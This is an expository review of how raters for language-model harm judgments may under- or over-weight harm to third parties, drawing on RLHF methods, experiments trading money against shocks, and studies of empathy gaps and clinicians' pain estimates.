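# Biases in human ratings of harm to other people, and the design of rater pools

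## How harm ratings are collected and who can bear the harm

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge the models' outputs. These people are called raters, or annotators in much of the literature, and the rater pool for an item is the set of people from whom a developer draws its raters. Developers use the judgments to train new models and to test finished ones. Many of the judgments concern whether a reply is harmful, which can mean abusive, dangerous or unfair to somebody. The person harmed is often someone other than the rater, which raises the question of whether raters give too little weight to harm to other people and, if so, what developers could do about it.

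Anthropic's 2026 system card for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers on outside platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

### The two rating tasks

In the simpler task, a rater sees one output and gives it a score or a label. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people scored AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt used to generate it, on a five-point scale from "Not at all Harmful" to "Completely Harmful". They answered two questions about each image, "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?", and could say they were unsure.

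In the other task, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers chose the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in adversarial conversations, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers largely let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. In a later check, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

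Some projects ask raters both to judge single answers and to compare pairs. The workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) first labelled each answer for safety, considering 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, parents judged whether 1,021 single replies were acceptable and also made 802 comparisons.

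Training a model takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model to predict the choices people would make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard recipe. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula ties rewards to choices:

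p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every reward would not change the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore show how harmful two outputs are relative to each other, but not how harmful either is in absolute terms. The method works whether raters pick the more harmful output or the less harmful one. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) used choices of the more harmful reply to train a model that gives such replies lower scores.

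The developer then trains the chatbot to write outputs with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that it relies on a proxy, because developers assume that what labellers reward in a controlled setting mirrors what users will want later. That assumption doesn't cover people who are neither labellers nor users.

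### Who can bear the harm

Researchers have used several classifications of the people a text can harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) lists the subject of the text, its reader, its apparent author and society at large. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses five groups, including model providers and publishers. For studying raters, it is more useful to classify the people who bear the harm by their relation to the conversation, which gives four possibilities.

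Kirk and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* that raters who label harmful text risk vicarious trauma, particularly when they are exposed to it repeatedly.

The harm can fall on the user, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot and becomes more dependent on it because of its replies. *CAREBench* covers emotional dependency among other subjects, with parents as the raters and children as the users in danger.

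A third party is someone affected by an output who is neither the user nor the rater. An example is a woman whose former partner uses the system to find her new address. Derczynski and colleagues consider third parties particularly vulnerable, since they have no say in the process and may not know that the text exists.

The last possible bearer of harm is a wider group. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a request to explain why businesses should not hire homeless people. An answer that complies harms homeless people in general, even though it names no one. Weapons research, an example from Rauh and colleagues, spreads the harm across an even wider group. The roles can overlap, since a homeless person rating the answer about hiring would also belong to the group it harms.

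Across all four, some text does harm when somebody reads it, such as a graphic description of violence, while other text does harm only when somebody uses it. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of fake comments that a campaign posts as the views of real people. A rater feels the distress of reading directly but has to imagine the harm from later use, which usually happens to a stranger.

Raters report both their own distress and harm to other people, and a single score can mix the two. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments that raters left in the image study. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion. One found it "very distressing and disturbing" to see someone run over. Others worried about people outside the task, for example that Africans might take offence at a picture. Content can cause one kind of harm without the other.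 A dry, accurate recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous but upsets few readers, while an honest account of a massacre upsets most of them and may do no further damage. Strong reactions to disturbing content are therefore weak evidence that raters consider how an output will affect the people it concerns.

### A rating as a weighted sum

A simple model makes it possible to say exactly what can go wrong. Suppose a rater values an output at

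benefit − sum over bearers of (weight × estimated harm)

and chooses between two outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as the rewards. A weight of 1 means that the harm counts in full, the same as an equally bad harm to anyone else. That benchmark is a moral assumption. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also treat social welfare as a weighted sum, and cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955: a social preference that obeys the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent wherever every individual is, must take this form. The theorem does not fix the weights.

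The closest published calculation is *SafetyAnalyst*, which uses a language model instead of human raters. The model lists everyone a reply might affect (more than ten stakeholders per request on average), how it might affect them, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect would be. A formula multiplies weights for these features and adds up the results. It has 28 adjustable numbers, including one that discounts later effects against immediate ones. None of them is specific to a stakeholder, so effects of the same kind, likelihood and severity count equally whether they fall on the user or a stranger. Human raters might not weigh effects on users and strangers equally, and nobody can look up the weights they use.

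A rater makes a weighting error when they know how bad a harm is for someone but give it too little or too much weight. They make an estimation error when they misjudge how bad the harm is. Omission is a fault in the task, which doesn't ask the rater about the people who bear the harm and so leaves their harm out of the sum. A later section covers how often published rating instructions do this. Wang and colleagues observe that safety labels rarely capture for whom a harm matters most. A rater may also have a personal stake in one of the answers, which distorts the benefit side of the sum.

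For example, a user might want a public post accusing a named neighbour of theft on thin evidence. Output A is the post as requested, and output B is toned down to a general appeal for information. Output A benefits the user by 2 more than B does, and harms the neighbour by 3 more. These numbers and the rater's errors in the table are invented.

| Rater | Estimated harm | Weight | Net value of A over B | Probability of choosing A |
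|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Weighting error | 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| Estimation error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both errors | 2 | 0.6 | +0.8 | 0.69 |
| Omission | none | none | +2 | 0.88 |
| Weighting error, upward | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

A rater who makes both errors computes 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 and picks the accusation 69% of the time. A rater who counts the true harm at full weight computes 2 − 3 = −1 and picks it 27% of the time. Either error alone removes the preference for the milder post. The bottom row covers the opposite error, since raters might protect the neighbour too much and do too little for a user who has a real grievance.

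Raters' choices alone don't show which of these errors they made. A rater who estimates the harm at 2 and weights it 0.6 makes the same choices as one who estimates it at 1.2 and weights it fully, or one who correctly estimates it at 3 and weights it 0.4, because the choice depends only on the product, which is 1.2 in each case. But the errors need different remedies. Information about what false accusations do to people might help the rater with the low estimate, but it would do little for the one who already knows and cares less.

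*Safe RLHF* has raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, which addresses part of this problem. Even the rater with both errors would then tend to call A more helpful and B less harmful, and the developer would decide how much helpfulness a given harm outweighs. The rater would no longer weigh benefit against harm, but would still estimate the neighbour's harm and, when two outputs harm different people, decide how much weight to give each person's harm.

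### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

A developer who distrusts a single rater might buy more labels. This would average out much of the error if raters err independently, some too high and some too low, but not if they all share the two errors in the example. A hundred labels would put the share choosing A at 0.69, with a 95% margin of about 0.09 either way. Ten thousand labels would shrink the margin to about 0.01 but would not move the estimate toward the correct share of 0.27. The reward model would still learn a gap of +0.8 instead of −1, and more data would make its estimate of that wrong gap more precise.

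*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same logic to another suspected bias, a drift in raters' choices under stressful working conditions. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measured effect, but its arithmetic applies here too. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose probability of choosing A is 0.15 higher, an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53, however many labels there are. Correlation between raters reduces precision without changing this bias. A thousand raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

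Training on the learned reward does not reduce the error either. In their idealised account, a shift of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the trained model's odds of producing A over B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The shift in the neighbour example is 1.8, so if λ is 0.5, again an invented value, the model's odds of writing the accusation are about 37 times what they would be under the correct reward.

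A more varied pool helps only to the extent that it adds raters without the bias. If half the labels came from error-free raters and half from raters with both errors, A's share would be 0.48, almost an even split, on a post that does more harm than good. A result proved by Wojtowicz and colleagues explains why the pool matters so much. If people's utilities are linear in the features the model uses, and requests in training resemble those in deployment, standard RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing one rater at random for each request and following that rater's choice. The neighbour is not one of the raters, so his interests count only as far as the raters care about people like him, unless the developer combines the ratings by some other method.

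### What would show under-weighting

To show that raters under-weight harm to other people, a study has to hold the harm fixed and change only who bears it. The experimenter could offer people money to let a given pain fall on themselves or on a stranger, and compare the smallest amounts they accept. If they under-weight the stranger's pain, they should accept less for it than for their own. In a rating task, the experimenter could ask raters how badly a post would hurt a neighbour if it targeted the neighbour, and how badly it would hurt them if it targeted them, and then compare their choices in cases where the two estimates match.

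Testing for estimation error requires outside evidence, such as the accounts of people who have borne the harm or a record of what happened to them. The natural test for omission is to mention the neighbour in the question given to a random half of the raters and see whether their choices differ from those of the other half. A difference would not by itself show omission, since the mention might also make raters care more about the neighbour.

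Most annotation studies instead compare the scores of different groups. In the image study, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher personal harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, and a randomly chosen Black rater scored higher than a randomly chosen White rater with probability 0.57. When raters were asked how harmful others would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. This is good evidence that the make-up of a pool affects its scores, but it can't show which group is right, because Rastogi and colleagues had no separate measure of the harm any image did. The higher-scoring group may have noticed real harm that the other missed, or it may have overestimated the harm, used the five-point scale differently, or reported more distress at the picture itself.

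In the same study, raters on average scored harm to others above harm to themselves, which does not fit easily with the idea that raters overlook other people. But neither the rater nor the user loses anything when the rater assigns a high score. The score is only an estimate, and a rater can make a high estimate of someone's harm and still give it little weight against the user's benefit.

Belonging to the group at risk also does not settle every disagreement. The people a slur targets can give nearly all the evidence there could be about whether it hurts. But a neighbour accused in a post may be as bad as the rater at predicting whether the post will get him fired, and a record of what happened after similar posts would be better evidence than either opinion.

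## How people weigh another person's pain against their own

Several teams have run experiments that keep the pain the same and change only who suffers it, which can reveal a weighting error. The best-known result comes from *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), in which most subjects gave up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people discount harm to strangers.

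### Trading money for shocks

Experimenters randomly assigned 160 adults to 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, according to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*. They matched the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold and told the deciders that the receivers' shocks were matched too. Each decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices. They kept the choices secret, so deciders had little reason to fear blame or revenge.

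On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to reduce their own shocks and 40p per shock to reduce the receiver's. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the receiver. Crockett and colleagues call this pattern hyperaltruism, meaning that people give up more to spare another person pain than to spare themselves the same pain. The same deciders were much less generous when they could give to charity, donating an average of only 20% of their winnings.

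These prices can be converted into the weights from the previous section if deciders valued money equally in both kinds of choice and believed that the shocks hurt both people equally. Under those assumptions, deciders gave the receiver's pain a weight of 2 when they paid to prevent shocks and about 1.7 when they took money for adding them, where a weight of 1 means equal concern.

Crockett and colleagues also fitted a model to the choices, which Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe:

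V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

V is the value of the more harmful option compared with the less harmful one, Δm is the extra money it brings, and Δs is the number of extra shocks. A decider whose harm-aversion parameter κ is 0 takes any profit regardless of the shocks, and as κ rises towards 1, deciders give up more and more profit to avoid a shock. Each decider has two values, κ_self for their own shocks and κ_other for the receiver's. The probability of choosing the more harmful option is sigmoid(βV), where a larger β means choices follow V more consistently.

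A decider is indifferent when V is zero, which happens when Δm/Δs, the price of one shock, equals κ/(1 − κ). In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity in Multiple Domains* (2020), Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues had 113 people make such choices online with imaginary money and shocks. They estimated an average κ of 0.45 for shocks to the receiver and 0.37 for shocks to oneself. A person with those values would charge 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 units of money for a shock to the receiver and 0.37/0.63 = 0.59 for a shock to themselves, or about 1.4 times as much for the receiver's pain.

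κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, so it could be higher for a stranger's pain because that pain weighs more or because people value money less when they earn it by hurting somebody. Yu and colleagues cite brain scans that favour the second explanation. In more hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's system for valuing rewards, responded less to money from the receiver's shocks than to money from their own. The scans showed no link, in any brain region, between hyperaltruism and a stronger response to the receiver's pain than to one's own. Brain activity is indirect evidence of what people value, but if the second explanation is right, some of the extra concern for strangers should disappear in a rating task, since the rater doesn't profit from the harm.

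### Where the extra concern disappears

Crockett and colleagues always gave the money to the decider. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) varied whether the decider or another person got the money, and which of them got the shocks. Sixty-three people, with an average age just under 20, accepted or rejected the same 100 offers in each of the four conditions. Each offer combined up to $2 with a shock of up to 8 on a ten-point pain scale. The other person was the next participant, who actually received the money and shocks.

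| Who gets the money | Who gets the shocks | Offers accepted | Influence of harm relative to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | Most | Below 1 |
| Self | Other | Fewer | About 1 |
| Other | Other | Fewer | About 1 |
| Other | Self | Fewest | Above 1 |

People accepted fewer offers when they would profit from a stranger's pain than when they would profit from their own, which replicates hyperaltruism. They accepted the fewest when they would take the shocks and the stranger would get the money. In terms of the weighted sum, they gave a stranger's pain at least as much weight as their own, but a stranger's gain much less than their own. These were separate dispositions, since the people who did most to protect the stranger from shocks were not especially willing to take shocks for the stranger's profit.

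The condition in which the stranger got both the money and the shocks is the most similar to rating a reply that could help or hurt its user, because the person deciding had nothing to gain or lose. People were more cautious for the stranger than for themselves, even though they had no profit from the stranger's pain to feel guilty about. They may have given extra weight to the stranger's pain or too little weight to the stranger's money. Volz and colleagues raise another possibility, that people played safe because they could not tell how much the shocks would hurt someone else. None of the four conditions matches the example of the neighbour accused of theft, where one stranger benefits and a different stranger suffers.

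Hyperaltruism also depends on whether the money is a gain or a loss. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people 240 choices each. In half of them, accepting more shocks brought more money, as in the original experiment. In the other half, it reduced a loss. With gains, κ was clearly higher for the other person than for oneself. With losses, the difference was too small to detect, and people chose the more painful option more often overall. Zhang and colleagues found that this change came from people no longer responding more strongly to the other person's shocks than to their own, rather than from losses making them care more about money.

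Their explanation is that people are hyperaltruistic when they see themselves as harming someone. In a second experiment, participants took either a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. Oxytocin restored hyperaltruism for losses and made participants more likely to describe the task as harming others. Someone who shocks another person to avoid a loss may feel less like a wrongdoer than someone who does it for a profit, although the shocks hurt just as much. A rater who picks the better of two replies probably doesn't feel like a wrongdoer at all.

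### Trading pain for pain

Money may be a poor measure of concern for others, since people could feel differently about it depending on where it came from. When people have to take on pain themselves to spare someone else, they give the other person's pain about the same weight as their own, on average. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015), in *Social redistribution of pain and money*, had 47 people divide 24 mild shocks between themselves and an anonymous recipient, by accepting a starting split or moving a fixed number of shocks. On average, the recipient got 12.16 shocks, almost exactly half. Fifteen people, or 32%, took more than half themselves and so were hyperaltruistic. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people divided time with a hand in ice water. Participants took 48% of the pain on average, and 30% took more than half.

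Story and colleagues modelled the choices with a weighted sum much like the one in the previous section, where a weight of 1 on the other person's outcome means equal concern. The average weight for pain was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.44), which is consistent with equal concern. For money, which 25 of the participants also divided, it was 0.81 (0.64 to 0.96). On average, participants under-weighted a stranger's money but not a stranger's pain.

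All these experiments used anonymous strangers. People's concern may also depend on how close they are to the victim. Social discounting is the tendency to value someone's welfare less the more socially distant they are. Researchers had mostly measured it with money until Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) used hypothetical pain in *Social discounting of pain*. They asked 67 online workers to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at 1 to an acquaintance at 100. The participants then imagined a treatment that would protect them from dementia but required a painful injection into the bone marrow. Either they or a "donor" from the list would have the injection, which would hurt for half an hour.

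Each participant made 18 choices about a donor at each of positions 1, 5, 14, 45 and 97 on the list. One person's pain was always 5 on a ten-point scale, and the other's ranged from 1 to 9. The participant faced the more severe pain as often as the donor did, so someone who cared equally about both would choose the donor's pain half the time. The average share of choices for the donor's pain was 0.40 for the closest person (95% interval 0.33 to 0.47), 0.50 for the fifth (0.44 to 0.56) and 0.57 for the forty-fifth (0.50 to 0.64). Participants therefore protected their closest friend or relative more than themselves, and an acquaintance slightly less than themselves.

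The researchers summarised this with the formula

U = u(x) × θ / (1 + K d)

where u(x) is the (negative) value of pain x when it is one's own, d is the donor's position on the list, K sets how quickly concern falls with distance, and θ raises or lowers concern for everyone else by the same proportion. One's own pain has to count in full, so θ is 1 when d is 0. (The copy of the article in PubMed Central has θ = 0 there, which would make one's own pain count for nothing.) For other people, a θ above 1 allows the weight to exceed 1 when they are close. This formula explained the choices far better than one without θ, in which another person's pain could never outweigh one's own.

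The article gives no fitted values for θ and K, so the weights in the table are calculated from two invented pairs of values, one in which concern falls steeply and one in which it falls gently.

| Position on the list | Share choosing the donor's pain | Weight if θ = 1.2 and K = 0.04 | Weight if θ = 1.03 and K = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

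The gentle curve is closer to the average behaviour at position 45. Suppose that a pain of 8 is twice as bad as a pain of 4, and that people choose consistently. Someone with a weight of 0.43 would then count a pain of 9 for the donor as 3.9, less than a pain of 5 for themselves. They would give the donor the pain in 16 of the 18 choices, a share of 0.89. With a weight of 0.81, they would do so in 10 of the 18, a share of 0.56, which is close to the observed average of 0.57. Real people are less consistent, and they differed from each other. Some hardly discounted other people's pain, while others favoured their closest person and treated everyone else about equally with themselves. The average could therefore include a few people who cared very little about acquaintances.

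The 47 people who divided real shocks with an anonymous recipient gave that person's pain a weight of about 1. Both curves imply a lower weight, because strangers should be even further away than position 100, where the gentle curve gives 0.64 and the steep one 0.24. A curve for imagined friends and acquaintances is evidently an unreliable guide to how people treat a stranger in the same experiment, and it might be just as unreliable for the strangers in a rating task.

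### From shocks to ratings

Most participants in these experiments were responsible for the pain and had to give something up to prevent it. They also knew roughly how bad it would be and that one particular person would feel it. A rater only says which reply is better, gives up nothing, and has to imagine who might suffer and how much. Some of these differences increase the weight a rater gives to another person's pain, and others reduce it.

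Yu and colleagues describe the experiment closest to rating, which comes from the same line of research as the original. People first made their own choices about money and shocks, then judged how blameworthy other people's choices were. They assigned more blame when a choice caused more extra shocks and less when it brought more extra profit. Their own harm aversion also affected how much each consideration mattered. So people with no stake in an outcome do weigh harm against benefit, and their judgments reflect their own values. The regression does not show how heavily they would have weighed the same pain if it had been their own, so we cannot tell from it whether they under-weighted other people's pain.

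Ratings hurt no one and cost the rater no money, but this may matter less than it seems. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found hyperaltruism even though they told participants that nobody would receive a shock and that their pay would not change. Participants chose fewer shocks in 46% of decisions about another person and 37% of decisions about themselves. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 212 people, the figures were 42% and 37%. In that experiment, κ was 0.41 for another person and 0.36 for oneself, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). These participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were more like typical raters than the students in the laboratory.

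Still, people may protect others less when the stakes are real than when they are imagined. FeldmanHall and colleagues expected this in *What we say and what we do* (2012) because, they argued, a real reward tempts people more than an imagined one. They also expected that most people asked to predict the outcome would predict the opposite. Their task made participants weigh personal profit against another person's pain. In *Moral Chivalry*, which used the same task, deciders could leave with up to £200 and could give up as much as £1 per round to prevent a shock. Crockett and colleagues explain in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* that they used real shocks because there was evidence that hypothetical judgments do not predict behaviour accurately.

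A rater may give a stranger's pain full weight only because doing so requires no sacrifice. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what people will do when they have money at stake. It is less serious for a developer, who wants to know which output is better, because the rating is still right.

But careful rating takes effort. In another task, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues let the same participants earn real money for themselves or for someone else by ticking boxes on a screen. The participants were much less willing to work for the other person, particularly when the work was hard. Working out who might suffer from a reply is also work for a stranger's benefit, so a rater who would give the neighbour's harm full weight after thinking about it might never do the thinking. This is an inference from a box-ticking task, and nobody in these experiments had to work out for themselves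 who might be harmed.

A rater's harm score may not reliably show how much weight they give that harm. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, participants could exert physical force to spare another person shocks, and rated how painful the shocks were for that person. The ratings correlated only weakly with how often participants chose to make the effort (r = 0.16, p = 0.27). With about 50 participants, a true correlation as high as 0.4 is still possible, but the result gives some reason not to treat high harm scores as proof of concern.

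The weight people give to another person's pain probably also varies between raters. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues combined their two samples, 325 people in all, and found that those with more empathic concern and less emotional apathy tended to avoid harming others and to work harder for them, though the link was moderate. People who were more hyperaltruistic in the shock task also tended to be less reluctant to work for others, with a correlation of 0.33. A rater pool can therefore contain some people who over-weight a stranger's pain and others who under-weight it, and its average depends partly on who signs up.

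### One victim and many

The experiments are least informative about harm to large groups, because each choice involved at most one other person. In the weighted sum, equal harms to 10,000 people should count 10,000 times as much as the same harm to one. If a rater is insensitive to the number of victims, their concern grows more slowly than that. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows with the square root of the number. Then 10,000 victims would count as 100, and each would have a weight of only 0.01. If the rater gave a single stranger twice the weight they gave themselves, each of the 10,000 would still have a weight of only 0.02. A rater who is strongly hyperaltruistic towards one person could therefore still severely under-weight a group, such as the homeless people affected by an answer about hiring.

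Rating scales can create the same insensitivity even if the rater cares in proportion to the number of people harmed. If a rater gives 4 out of 5 to a post that would cost one person their job, a post that would cost 10,000 people their jobs can score only one point more. A rater comparing two outputs can reject the one that harms more people. But when that output is also more useful to the user, the choice again depends on how much more 10,000 victims matter to the rater than one.

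## How people estimate suffering they are not feeling

Deciders in the shock experiments knew roughly how much pain a shock would cause, but raters don't have that information. To judge the harm of a post that calls a neighbour a thief, a rater has to imagine what living on that street would be like for the neighbour afterwards.

People may underestimate suffering they are not feeling, partly because of the empathy gap, the difficulty of appreciating a feeling, such as pain, while not having it. But observers sometimes imagine more suffering than the people concerned report.

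### Judging pain while comfortable

Most laws against torture define it by how severe the pain is, so anyone applying them has to estimate what someone else would feel. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments on how people make that estimate for three interrogation tactics: exposure to cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. Participants estimated how painful a tactic was and decided whether it counted as torture. Some did this while feeling a mild version of the pain the tactic causes. They held an arm in ice water, stood outside in the Chicago cold, took part while exhausted after a day's work and an evening class, or played a game in which the other players excluded them (Carnegie Mellon University, *Crossing the Line*, 2011). The rest judged the same tactics in comfort.

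In all four experiments, the people in mild pain thought the tactic was more painful and were more likely to call it torture. Raters make a similar decision when they apply a rule against content that causes severe distress. Two raters can accept the same rule and still label the same content differently because they imagine different amounts of distress.

The difference alone does not show whether people in pain exaggerated or people in comfort underestimated. The fourth experiment indicated that people in comfort underestimated. Still, no ethical experiment can compare either group's estimates with real torture, so the conclusion depends on how well mild pain stands in for severe pain.

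Participants who had felt the pain a few minutes earlier judged the tactics much like those who had never felt it. Loewenstein concluded that people can empathise with a pain only while they are feeling it. If he is right, recruiting raters who have suffered a harm in the past would do little to correct estimates of how much it hurts.

Much of the harm that text does is social, such as humiliation or rejection. In *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain*, Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald (2011) looked for the same gap in estimates of social pain, using an online ball-tossing game called Cyberball. Participants believed they were playing with two other people, but a computer controlled both. Included players got the ball on a third of the throws and excluded players on only a tenth. Participants then estimated how they would feel after five unpleasant events. Two were social rejections, such as finding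 out that close friends had not invited them to a party, and the other three included finding a spider in bed. According to Live Science's *'Empathy Gap'*, excluded players rated the rejections an average of 4.6 on an 11-point scale, and included players rated them 3.7. The two groups' ratings of the other events did not differ, so exclusion had not simply made people rate everything as worse. In a further experiment, telling players they had done badly on an intelligence test did not raise their ratings of rejection.

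Nobody in that comparison was actually rejected by their friends, so there was no true value to check the estimates against. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes another experiment that did have one. One person played the game and was left out while another watched. Afterwards, the player reported how much it had hurt and the observer estimated it. Observers who believed the player was on a different team underestimated the pain, while the estimates of those who believed they were on the same team did not differ detectably from the player's own report.

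This result complicates Loewenstein's conclusion, because the observers on the same team were not being excluded themselves. Identifying with the victim seems to have been enough to change their estimates. The problem is therefore worse for ratings of attacks on groups, since many raters will see the people under attack as members of another group.

People also misjudge their own past feelings. A week after the game, excluded players remembered their mood as better than they had reported at the time, while included players remembered theirs accurately. A person who says an insult "wasn't so bad" may therefore be remembering it as less painful than it was.

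Low estimates can affect what people do about a harm. In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played the game and then read about a boy, Roger, who bullied a girl, Anna. Excluded teachers thought the bullying was more painful for Anna than included teachers did, and wanted the school to give her more support. On a seven-point scale of punishment for Roger, excluded teachers averaged 4.8 and included teachers averaged 3.8. Nordgren suggested to Live Science that teachers should get training that simulates experiences like bullying. But if social pain works like the pain in the torture experiments, the benefit of the training might disappear within minutes.

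### What doctors see and what patients report

Hospitals offer a larger test, because doctors routinely estimate pain and most patients can report theirs. Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues (*Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, 2022) collected ratings from 77 patients with abdominal, flank or back pain at two emergency departments in Saudi Arabia. Each physician estimated the pain from 0 to 10 without asking for the patient's score. The physicians' ratings averaged 6.3 and the patients' averaged 7.0. The physician's rating was lower in 70.1% of cases, higher in 16.9% and the same in 13.0%.

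An average difference of 0.7 sounds small for a mistake that seven in ten physicians made. The two groups of cases explain why.

| Cases | Number | Patients' average rating | Physicians' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician lower than patient | 54 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Physician equal or higher | 23 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| All | 77 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Physicians' ratings were 2.3 points too low in cases where the patient gave the higher number and 3.1 points too high in cases where the physician did, and these errors largely cancelled out. Some of this pattern is automatic, because sorting cases this way makes the gap in each group look large. But physicians' ratings also stayed closer to the middle of the scale and varied less than patients' did, with a standard deviation of 2.0 against 3.1.

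However, the low scores in the second group look unreliable. Of those 23 patients, 21 said their pain was unbearable, which is hard to reconcile with an average score of 4.1 out of 10. Some may have misunderstood the scale. If so, a few of the apparent overestimates were correct, and the true gap was wider than 0.7.

Researchers reviewed 80 studies of this kind, published between 1990 and 2016 and covering 20,496 patients. They counted a difference only if it reached 10% of the scale, so the 0.7-point difference in Saudi Arabia would not have counted. Health professionals underestimated pain in 62 of the 80 studies and overestimated it in one. Of the 11 studies with the best methods, 10 found underestimation. This is the strongest evidence that observers' estimates tend to be too low, even when judging pain accurately is part of their job.

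The reviewers also found that the error tended to grow with the severity of the pain. *Medical Evidence Influence on Inpatients and Nurses Pain Ratings Agreement* cites earlier work by the same team in which hospital nurses underestimated pain more often, and overestimated it less often, as patients reported more of it. This is partly because the scale has limits, since nobody can overestimate a pain of 10 or underestimate a pain of 0. Whatever the cause, if raters behave like nurses, their scores will be least accurate for the worst harms and will understate the difference between a bad output and a terrible one.

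All these studies treat the patient's own rating as the true level of pain. Craig (2020), in *A child in pain*, argues that this puts too much trust in self-reports. People adjust what they say to suit their audience and what they hope to gain, and many children admit to having hidden or exaggerated pain. Children also give higher ratings when the lowest point on the scale is a happy face, because a child who is not in pain isn't necessarily happy. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have been more objective than the patients.

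Exaggeration could explain some of the gap in hospitals, where patients may get stronger medicine by reporting a high pain rating. It is a less convincing explanation for the excluded Cyberball players, who had no treatment to gain. People who report harm from a chatbot's output probably fall in between, because some of them want the company to change something.

### Why experience may not help

Evidence from medicine gives little support for the idea that raters improve with practice, and some reason to think they get worse. Solomon (2001) reviewed the literature in *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings* and concluded that clinicians' underestimation of patients' pain appears to grow with clinical experience.

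Later studies suggest that the effect is small if it exists. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue* (Gleichgerrcht and Decety, 2014), 1,199 South American physicians watched the same 12 short videos of people in pain. Those with more than the average of about 20 years in practice rated the pain 0.16 standard deviations lower than the others did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen less experienced physician would give a higher rating than a more experienced one about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Adjusting for age hardly changed the result. In the Saudi emergency departments, the physicians who underestimated pain had served an average of 7.5 years, about the same as the others' 7.3, but 77 cases are too few to reveal a small effect.

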